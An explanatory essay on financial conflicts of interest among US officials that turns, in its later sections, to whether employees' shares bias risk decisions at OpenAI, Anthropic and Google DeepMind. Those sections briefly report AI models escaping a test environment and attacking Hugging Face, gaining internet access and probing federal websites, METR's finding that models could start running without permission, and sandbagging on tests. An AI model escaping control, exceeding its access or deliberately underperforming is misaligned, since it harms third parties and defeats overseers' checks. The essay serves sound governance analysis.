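Officials whose shares have risen a great deal can face a large capital gains tax bill when they sell. In 1989 Congress created the certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax. The official must obtain it before selling. The other main conditions are to reinvest in US government debt or diversified investment funds within 60 days and to report the sale to the tax authorities, as stated in the certificate that the Office of Government Ethics (2025) issued to Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel.

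Suppose an official bought shares for $100,000 and they are now worth $1 million. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8%, so selling without a certificate costs $214,200 in tax (23.8% of $900,000). With a certificate, she pays nothing yet and can invest the full $1 million, but for tax purposes her new fund keeps the old purchase price of $100,000. If the fund then grows by 50% and she sells it, ignoring state taxes:

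| | With a certificate | Without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax when she sells the shares | $0 | $214,200 |
| Amount she invests in the fund | $1,000,000 | $785,800 |
| Value after 50% growth | $1,500,000 | $1,178,700 |
| Tax when she sells the fund | $333,200 | $93,510 |
| Money left | $1,166,800 | $1,085,190 |

The certificate leaves her $81,610 better off, all of it from investing the $214,200 she would otherwise have paid in tax at the start. The deferral is in effect an interest-free loan from the government. If she keeps the fund until she dies, her heirs may never owe tax on the original gain.

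Special government employees and members of Congress cannot use certificates of divestiture. Part-time advisers, who may have the largest outside interests, therefore have the strongest tax reason to keep those interests.

### Trades at the Federal Reserve

Interest rates affect almost everyone, so section 208 does little to stop the people who set them from owning shares. The Federal Reserve relied mostly on its own rules, which banned bank stocks, Treasury securities, and trading around meetings of its rate-setting committee.

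In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made many stock trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed had traded in real estate investment trusts while warning publicly about commercial property. Both men said their trades complied with the rules, but they left within weeks. Rosengren cited his health, although Rugaber writes in *Fed imposes sweeping new limits on policymakers’ investments* that the trades forced both men out. In 2024 the Fed's inspector general found that the trading had created the appearance of a conflict but had not broken the law.

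The Federal Reserve (2022) adopted much stricter rules in February 2022. The law firm Orrick (2022) lists the banned assets, and Fortune (2022) describes the change to the blackout dates.

| Limit | Rule for senior officials |
|---|---|
| Assets they may not buy | Individual stocks, and funds that invest in one sector |
| Assets they may not hold | Individual bonds, agency securities, cryptocurrencies, commodities, foreign currencies |
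| Banned transactions | Derivatives, short sales, buying securities with borrowed money |
| Notice | 45 days before any purchase or sale, with no right to cancel, plus prior approval |
| Holding period | At least one year |
| Blackout dates | Around each policy meeting (one day longer than before) and during market stress |
| Disclosure | Within 30 days, now including the presidents of the regional banks |

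Much of the protection comes from the notice period. The committee meets eight times a year, or about once every 45 days, so by the time a trade goes through, the Fed has usually held another meeting and announced its decision. An official who learns something in the meantime can't back out. As in preregistration, the official has to commit before seeing the information that would make cheating profitable.

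The rules are much better at preventing suspicious trades than at removing officials' financial stake in their own decisions. Fed officials can still own broad stock funds, and few people have more influence over the stock market as a whole. A governor with $3 million in such a fund would gain $30,000 if a rate cut raised share prices by 1%. Removing that stake would mean keeping savings in cash, but the Fed also influences the return on cash.

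### Later breaches

Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed in October 2022 that investment managers had traded for him on blackout dates over several years. He said he had not known about individual trades. The inspector general later found no evidence that he had used confidential information.

Adriana Kugler's case came after the Fed adopted stricter rules. She joined its board in 2023, and in 2024 she disclosed that her husband had bought shares in Apple and the restaurant chain Cava in violation of the rules. She missed a policy meeting in July 2025 and resigned in August without giving a reason. That November, the Office of Government Ethics released a form showing further trades in individual stocks, some on blackout dates. The Fed's ethics officer had refused to certify the form and referred the matter to the inspector general. A Fed official told reporters that the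 chair, Jerome Powell, had refused Kugler's request for a waiver to deal with prohibited holdings before the July meeting.

According to the form, her husband made some of the trades without her knowledge. If so, those trades could hardly have biased her votes on interest rates. But a rule that excused a spouse's trades whenever the official didn't know about them would be very easy to evade, so the Fed has good reason to enforce its own rule strictly.

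These cases came to light because officials have to file detailed records. The records show breaches of the rules but not whether a holding changed any official's vote. No published study appears to have compared Fed decisions before and after 2022 to find out.

### Trading profits in Congress

Researchers have studied trading by members of Congress more thoroughly. They usually calculate an abnormal return, which is how much more a stock gains after the purchase than the market or similar stocks do. In *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that senators' purchases from 1993 to 1998 beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month. That is roughly 10% a year, a margin professional fund managers rarely match.

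The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress. It also required them to disclose trades within 30 days of receiving notice of them, and no later than 45 days after the trade itself. *Do Senators and House Members Beat the Stock Market?* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2022) found that the stocks senators bought after the Act did slightly worse than similar stocks.

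The Act probably doesn't explain the difference. Eggers and Hainmueller (2013), in *Capitol Losses*, found that members' portfolios had already trailed the market by 2 to 3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2008. Either the advantage had disappeared before Congress passed the law, or it was never as large as the first study suggested. Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) describes the Act as rarely enforced, which also makes a strong effect less likely.

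Averages over 535 members may also hide a few who know much more than the rest. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, compared members who became congressional leaders with similar members who did not. The two groups had similar returns beforehand, but after their promotion the leaders did better by 47 percentage points a year. This difference-in-differences comparison is more convincing than a simple average. But very few members become leaders, so a handful of very successful traders could account for much of the difference.

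### Sales by SEC staff

SEC staff learn about investigations before investors do. Rajgopal and White, in *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (2014), used a freedom of information request to get records of the staff's trades. They calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that bought what the staff bought and bet against what the staff sold. For US stocks, this portfolio beat the market by about 8.5% a year. The gain came almost entirely from the sales, some of which took place shortly before the SEC announced an enforcement action against the company.

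The SEC replied that its ethics office had approved the trades and that its policy had required most of the sales. An employee who joins an investigation of a company may have to sell its shares first. The price then falls when the investigation becomes public, and the employee has avoided a loss without intending to.

Both accounts could be partly true, and returns alone can't distinguish between them. Even if the SEC's account is right, the rule's timing is a flaw, because an employee who divests on joining an investigation may already know enough to benefit from the sale. Requiring staff to sell individual stocks when they join the agency would remove the conflict before they learned anything useful, and the Fed's rules come closer to this.

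### Profit from knowledge and bias in decisions

Trading returns are a poor measure of biased judgment. Suppose a senator hears in private that a bank is failing and sells her shares in it. The loss she avoids would show up in a study of returns, but she may not have changed any official decision. The same study would miss a senator who keeps his bank shares for 20 years, earns the same return as everyone else and votes against every new banking rule. Notice periods and blackout dates mainly prevent trades like the first senator's, while only divestment or recusal deals with a conflict like the second's.

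A few researchers have studied officials' decisions directly. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, Tahoun and van Lent (2019) found that members of Congress with more of their own money in financial companies were more likely to support the 2008 bank bailout. Their investments may not have caused their votes, since members who trusted banks may have been more willing to buy the shares and to rescue the industry. Wei and Zhou also found that leaders bought shares in companies that later received more government contracts. The leaders may have steered contracts to those companies or only known that the contracts were coming.

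### Judges who owned shares in the companies before them

A judge's ruling has a named winner and loser, so a conflict is easier to identify than in a vote on a broad bill. Federal law is also stricter for judges than for other officials. Judges must step aside from a case if they, their spouse or a minor child owns even one share in a party. If a judge discovers the conflict after spending substantial time on a case, the law sometimes lets them sell the shares and continue.

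Grimaldi, Jones and Palazzolo (2021) of the *Wall Street Journal* compared judges' financial disclosures with court records in *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law by Hearing Cases Where They Had a Financial Interest*. The 131 judges had heard 685 such cases since 2010. Many blamed clerical errors, such as incomplete lists of their holdings or a subsidiary whose name they did not recognize. After the reporters asked about the cases, 56 of the judges had court clerks notify the parties in 329 cases, which allowed the parties to ask for a new judge.

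About two thirds of the contested rulings favored the judge's financial interest. That figure alone shows little about bias, because large companies usually win some kinds of rulings regardless of who the judge is. Federal courts assign many cases more or less at random, so researchers could compare these rulings with those of judges who owned no shares in the same companies.

Congress responded with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of May 2022. It requires judges to report securities trades within 45 days and requires the courts to put financial disclosures in a searchable online database. Before this, people had to request a judge's disclosure and might wait months for it. A party to a lawsuit can now check the judge's shares early in the case. Disclosure is more useful here than when a doctor tells a patient about a consulting fee, because the party can use the information to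 enforce a clear rule. But nobody appears to have repeated the newspaper's count to see whether violations have fallen.

### The NIH rules of 2005

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides better evidence about the drawbacks of strict rules. In December 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that some senior NIH scientists had taken large consulting fees from drug companies. In February 2005 the NIH banned its staff from consulting for drug and biotechnology companies and told thousands of them to sell their shares in such companies.

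Scientists objected, and the final rules that August kept the consulting ban but weakened the divestment rule. Only about 200 senior officials had to sell shares, and they could keep up to $15,000 worth in each company.

In *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies*, Zinner, DesRoches and colleagues (2010) surveyed NIH scientists a few years after the agency tightened its rules. The share who reported any relationship with industry had fallen from 52% to 33%. The researchers found no effect on usual measures of scientific productivity, such as publications. Yet 80% of the scientists considered the rules too restrictive, and 77% thought they made it harder for the NIH to do its work, while 45% thought they had improved public trust.

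An earlier NIH survey, in 2006, found that almost 40% of the agency's researchers were looking for another job or considering it because of the rules. People who say this often stay, so the figure probably overstates the losses. The later survey probably understates them, because it missed scientists who had left or never applied. Still, the unchanged productivity suggests the rules did less damage than the scientists feared. Neither survey measured whether research or official decisions became less biased, which was the purpose of the rules.

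### The proposed ban for Congress

Members of Congress could still buy and sell individual stocks in early December 2026. On July 22 the House voted 232–198 for a bill to stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying new ones. The bill would have let them keep stocks they already owned and sell them after giving 7 to 14 days' public notice. Violators would have owed $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, plus any profit from the trade.

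House Republicans added a voter photo ID requirement to the lawmakers' stock trading bill, and most Democrats opposed the requirement. On September 30, the bill got 53 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate (Roll Call, *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate*, 2026).

Even without the voting provision, the bill would have done little about bias, because a member with $2 million in oil shares could have kept them and continued voting on energy policy. Two other proposals would have dealt with existing holdings. A Senate committee approved a ban on owning stocks in 2025, and a bipartisan House group proposed that members sell their stocks within 90 days of taking office. Both proposals stalled. The House proposal did so because Democratic leaders also wanted to cover the president and vice president.

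ABC News reported on December 4, 2026, that the House would vote the following week on a version covering the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court (*House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS*). It too would stop purchases and require at least seven days' notice of sales. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader and likely next speaker, promised that in January his party would pass a broader trading ban.

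### David Sacks and AI policy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee, while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and the firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. Sacks also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. He kept many of his stakes in private start-ups, which are harder to sell.

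The White House gave Trump's tech adviser, David Sacks, a waiver dated March 5, 2025, that let him work on matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," according to The Lever. Such matters include rules for the whole industry but not decisions about one company. The White House also waived restrictions for his AI investments. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. In December 2025, he helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

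Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quotes the crypto waiver in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In the waiver, the White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but reasoned that his remaining private crypto stakes were too small to matter because they made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

A percentage is a weak test for a very rich person. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million, more than 2,500 times the $15,000 limit on ordinary officials' shares in a company. The argument for percentages is that a billionaire may care less about a given sum than someone on a salary. But the older FDA test for advisers used both a percentage and a dollar limit, and excluded anyone whose stake exceeded $100,000, however rich they were.

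Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied that selling had cost him a great deal and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The crypto waiver, however, states that the White House consulted the office, as the law requires, but that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director the month before.

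Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that allows no more than 130 days of work in a year. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced an inquiry into whether he had exceeded that limit. By July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a page by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him.

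Nobody has shown that Sacks's investments changed his advice. He argued for light regulation, as an investor would, but many people with no AI shares hold the same view. The waivers allowed him to shape policy for an industry in which he had a large stake. The public could not check the White House's figures because, as Warren's letter noted, his financial disclosure form was confidential.

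## Who makes risk decisions at AI companies and what they own

AI companies can let employees who own their shares help decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. The companies need no waiver for this, whereas the White House had to write one before David Sacks could work on AI policy while holding AI investments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules for these risk decisions, but much less about the finances of the people who make them.

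### From test results to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Before a release, staff run tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. The results help them place the model in one of three tiers for most types of risk. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known threat.

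OpenAI calls its decision about a model's risk tier "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," so a test score alone does not settle it. The evidence can include outside experts' views. When staff could not rule out that a model had reached a higher tier, they have sometimes treated it as if it had. This is cautious, but people can disagree about what the evidence rules out, and a financial stake could affect their answer.

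OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends how to handle the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers those risks, top management can accept or reject the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 let this committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

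On safety and security matters, the same terms require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But directors who sincerely underestimated a risk could obey that instruction and still be biased. Some of the procedure may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

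The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, in what the company called streamlining before a public share offering. But OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, which probably gives Jain and the advisory group more influence over the overall assessment.

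Some decisions have to be made within minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue and leaves less room for optimism than a holistic judgment does.

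OpenAI has also begun to formalize its training decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing certain advanced training runs. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

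### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's councils

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

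A commitment made in advance limits what a conflicted person can decide later, as registering an outcome does in a drug trial. Amodei's statement leaves the judgment to whoever leads the company at the time. Those leaders may judge better with more evidence, as the *Annals* editors argued about outdated trial plans, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they have kept their word.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, relies on periodic risk reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. It includes procedures for writing and publishing the reports and for having outsiders review some of them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes "veto points" at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could object to a big advance in capabilities.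 But he thinks the system depends mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people from outside Anthropic who can appoint a majority of its board. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs their approval. The trustees rely on others for information about the company, and Anthropic must brief them regularly.

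Committees of insiders handle many risk decisions at Google DeepMind. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, that recommends safety measures. A second group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews projects, and the chief operating officer was one of its two chairs. Under the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies decide whether the safety evidence for a model with dangerous capabilities is good enough for release. Neither document describes an outside body comparable to the Trust.

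### What the decision-makers own

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all pay employees partly in shares. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, Reuters reported. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that investors had valued it at $380 billion. Both valuations have probably changed a great deal since, so they give only a rough idea of what employees' shares are worth now.

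OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. OpenAI did not say how much of that 47% belonged to the people who make risk decisions.

More is known about a few individuals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and the restructuring gave him none. But he has had other financial interests in OpenAI's success. For example, he was a large shareholder in Reddit when it signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but a donor who cares deeply about a charity may still want the price to rise so that the charity receives more.

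Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are financially disinterested, meaning they own no part of the company. OpenAI has said the same of its independent directors, from whom it chooses the members of its Safety and Security Committee. But the committee's members also help run a foundation whose stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. When OpenAI's value rises, they do not profit personally, but the foundation has more to spend on its causes.

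None of the three companies appears to publish what the members of its internal safety committees own, or how much of their wealth it represents. US-listed companies must report the shareholdings of their directors and top executives, as Alphabet does and OpenAI would have to after a public offering, but this requirement does not cover most safety committee members. Outsiders may face more scrutiny. OpenAI's protocols for the independent researchers who assess its models from inside the company cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

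Shares can also affect whether employees speak up. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. OpenAI then dropped the policy and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo's case shows that some people will refuse to sign even with a large stake, but the public is less likely to hear criticism from those who signed.

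### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report serious dangers.

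New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Neither law limits what decision-makers may own or requires them to recuse themselves from decisions because of a financial stake. A company could comply even if everyone on its safety committee held millions of dollars in its shares. OpenAI wrote its May framework partly to satisfy SB 53, and the framework's section on responsibility for managing risk does not mention anyone's finances. The whistleblower protection could help indirectly, because an employee who thought colleagues were ignoring a danger could report it with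 less fear of retaliation.

### An invented example of a six-week delay

Suppose a researcher on a company's safety committee owns $4 million of its shares. The company is about to release a model, and the committee is considering a six-week delay that would remove any chance of a serious accident but let a competitor release a similar model first. The figures are invented.

| What happens | Value of her shares |
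|---|---|
| Release on schedule, no accident | $4.40 million |
| Six-week delay | $4.16 million |
| Release on schedule, serious accident | $1.00 million |

The delay costs her $240,000 if there would have been no accident, and saves her $3.16 million if there would have been one. Let p be the chance of an accident. On average, releasing on schedule leaves her with 4.40 − 3.40p million dollars, compared with 4.16 million after a delay. The two are equal when

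p = (4.40 − 4.16) / (4.40 − 1.00) ≈ 7%

If she cared only about money, she would vote for the delay only when she thought the chance of an accident was above 7%. Because the accident could kill 50 people, most of the public would presumably want the company to wait six weeks at a much lower risk. Even if an accident made her shares worthless, the threshold would fall only to about 5.5%, because she can't lose more than she owns.

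A chance to sell would make her less cautious. If she could sell half her shares straight after the release or the delay, before any accident came to light, an accident would cost her only $1.7 million. The threshold would then double to about 14%.

### Whether shares favor speed or caution

The argument that equity favors speed is strongest when competing companies are close in capability. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead, and the customers who want the best model, after a short delay. Employees with equity would feel this loss quickly, while an accident caused by moving too fast might never happen.

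Others would reply that shareholders, including employees with shares, have good reason to be careful, since a serious accident could ruin the company. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives this some support. After its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its research until it had better security. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

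Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in copying those practices when candidates told them this. If responsible practices also attract customers, they could make a company more valuable. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would be hard to explain if its leaders always followed their financial interest.

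Equity probably encourages companies to prevent accidents that are likely, visible and easy to trace to them, but it gives weaker protection against unlikely disasters whose costs would fall mainly on other people. Arthur Andersen's partners owned their accounting firm, but the danger of ruin did not keep them careful enough, and they lost the firm after the Enron scandal.

Shares may also matter less than either side thinks. Many people join AI companies because they believe in what the companies are building, and they might favor a release even if they owned no shares. If so, forcing them to sell their shares would remove only part of the bias, just as ending commissions would for the Canadian financial advisers.

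### Recent decisions to slow down

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. It later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It had also paused some training for two weeks that summer. On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

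On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (whether the model behaves as intended). The delay did not follow an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

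The benefit of the training delay may be smaller than its cost. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while smaller-scale research continued. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model better, and the estimate does not measure whether it succeeded.

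These decisions are evidence that people with shares will sometimes agree to slow down, but they are weak evidence about whether shares bias decisions on average. A biased committee might approve a delay when the danger was obvious, but choose six weeks when a committee without shares would have chosen six months. Researchers had to compare thousands of ratings to detect affiliation bias among stock analysts.

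A delay can also serve a company's financial interests. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure over misuse of their models. OpenAI later said its training pause began on September 20, five days before it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If that date is right, publicity about the disclosure cannot have prompted the pause. However, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company decided on the pause within hours of the disclosure, which would suggest a response to bad publicity.

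A decision to continue is just as ambiguous as a decision to pause. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. A company with good safeguards would say this, but so might one where the expense of a pause had led staff to persuade themselves that their safeguards were good.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need records of the decisions that do not make the news. They would need to know how often leaders rejected a safety committee's advice, whether members with more shares voted differently, and what people without shares would have concluded from the same evidence. None of the three companies appears to have published such records, so no one has measured bias in AI risk decisions the way researchers have for stock ratings and drug trials.

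## Which safeguards could carry over to AI companies

Without records of how AI companies make risk decisions, nobody can say how much a given safeguard would reduce bias in those decisions. We can still ask whether AI companies have the conditions that made each safeguard work elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a company plans to use 200 tasks to test whether a new model can break into well-defended computer systems. Its safety committee agrees beforehand that if the model solves 60% or more, the company will delay the release until it has stronger protections. The model solves 123 tasks, or 61.5%.

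Committee members could get the release back on schedule without lying. The margin of error on 200 tasks is about seven points, so one member could sincerely argue that the model's true success rate may be below the 60% threshold. Another could find faults in some tasks, and discarding eight that the model solved would leave a score of 115 out of 192, or 59.9%. Staff could also repeat the test with new tasks of the same difficulty. If the model's true success rate is 61.5%, about three in ten such tests would come out below 60% by chance, and the lowest of three would be below 60% about two thirds of the time.

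### Registering a test before running it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors of AI companies register their questions, measurements and success criteria before they know the results. For the 200 tasks, a complete plan would also specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and who may declare a task faulty. It would state that a score of 60% or more counts regardless of the margin of error. The committee could still discard eight tasks, but anyone who read the plan would see that the committee had broken its own rule.

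In medicine and economics, registering study plans seemed to restrain researchers most when the plans were complete and someone compared them with the results. AI companies don't yet meet either condition. They publish general frameworks for risk decisions but don't appear to register full plans for individual tests.

Illinois will make part of this compulsory from January 2028, when the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not appear to stop a company from raising its threshold from 60% to 65% after seeing a score of 61.5%, as long as it publishes its reasons in time. Readers would at least learn of the change,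 whereas many medical journals did not tell readers when authors switched outcomes.

A drug company wants its product to score well in a trial, but an AI company hoping to release a model wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Staff can get a low score by not trying very hard, for example by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools, so the plan has to set a minimum effort. That minimum would not help if the model itself deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), which Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to look for separately.

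Staff could write a new test plan for each model a few days before testing begins, so each plan would only have to last until the test is over. This would address the usual objection that AI tests go out of date quickly. A threshold chosen in January may mean little by June if new models solve nearly every task or staff discover a better way to draw out a model's abilities, which is a good reason not to keep the same thresholds for years.

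The need for secrecy is easier to deal with. Publishing the tasks could help attackers or let the answers leak into a model's training data. The company could instead deposit the plan with an outside body, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the plan but would later show whether anyone had altered it.

### An outside committee with access to unreleased results

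The monitoring committee for AstraZeneca's vaccine trial could correct the company because it had already seen newer data and could complain to a public agency. An equivalent committee at an AI company would see the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release and advise whether to go ahead. But company staff normally run these tests and see the scores first. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which a company cannot watch or influence an auditor's work. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out technology for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

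Outsiders have recently gained much more access to AI companies' models and records. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR's staff could test the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that these models could plausibly have started running on their own on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to shut down.

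The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and each could redact information about itself. METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Committees in commercial drug trials face similar pressure from their sponsors.

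The pilot was not tied to any release, so METR was not advising on whether to release a model. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has also evaluated individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. A standing committee would add continuity and a right to be consulted. Some companies already have bodies that could take on this role, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although its members would need their own technical staff.

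Companies' legitimate secrets limit what a committee can publish more than what it can see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group within METR. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies routinely examine sensitive material, sometimes in closed rooms or on the company's own computers.

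After the score of 61.5%, a committee like this could record its advice before the company's leaders decided. The leaders could still release the model against that advice, just as a drug company can continue a trial against advice. The committee would have more influence if its charter let it tell a regulator when the leaders did this. Its members might need legal protection, because the whistleblower provisions in the Illinois act cover only employees who work on safety incidents.

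### Safety staff with separate pay and managers

As banks did with analysts and bankers, AI companies could separate the people who assess risks from those who manage products. They could give risk assessors their own budget and managers, and stop product managers from influencing their pay. This separation would be harder than it was at banks, because safety researchers can't test a model and fix the problems they find without working closely with the people training it. Requiring a lawyer to attend every conversation between the two groups would also slow down the safety work.

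Separate reporting lines would also leave the main conflict in place. The 2003 Settlement barred any link between analysts' pay and banking revenue, but a safety researcher who owns shares gains when the whole company succeeds, whoever sets her salary. Companies would also have to pay these researchers differently, such as in cash or with a bonus for accurately forecasting a model's capabilities. The sanctioned banks also faced punishment and outside monitoring, which probably accounted for part of the improvement at those banks, and no AI regulator has imposed anything similar.

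Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a more limited separation based on the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, which has three lines of defense. The people who build a product manage its risks, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, so a product manager cannot suppress their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, how often they should audit and whether to hire them from outside.

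Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down and that senior managers can capture it. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. If a company paid its internal auditors in shares, they would have the same conflict as the rest of its staff. They could still help with questions of fact, such as whether staff declared the eight tasks faulty before or after seeing the score, because establishing this takes less independence than judging whether the model is safe.

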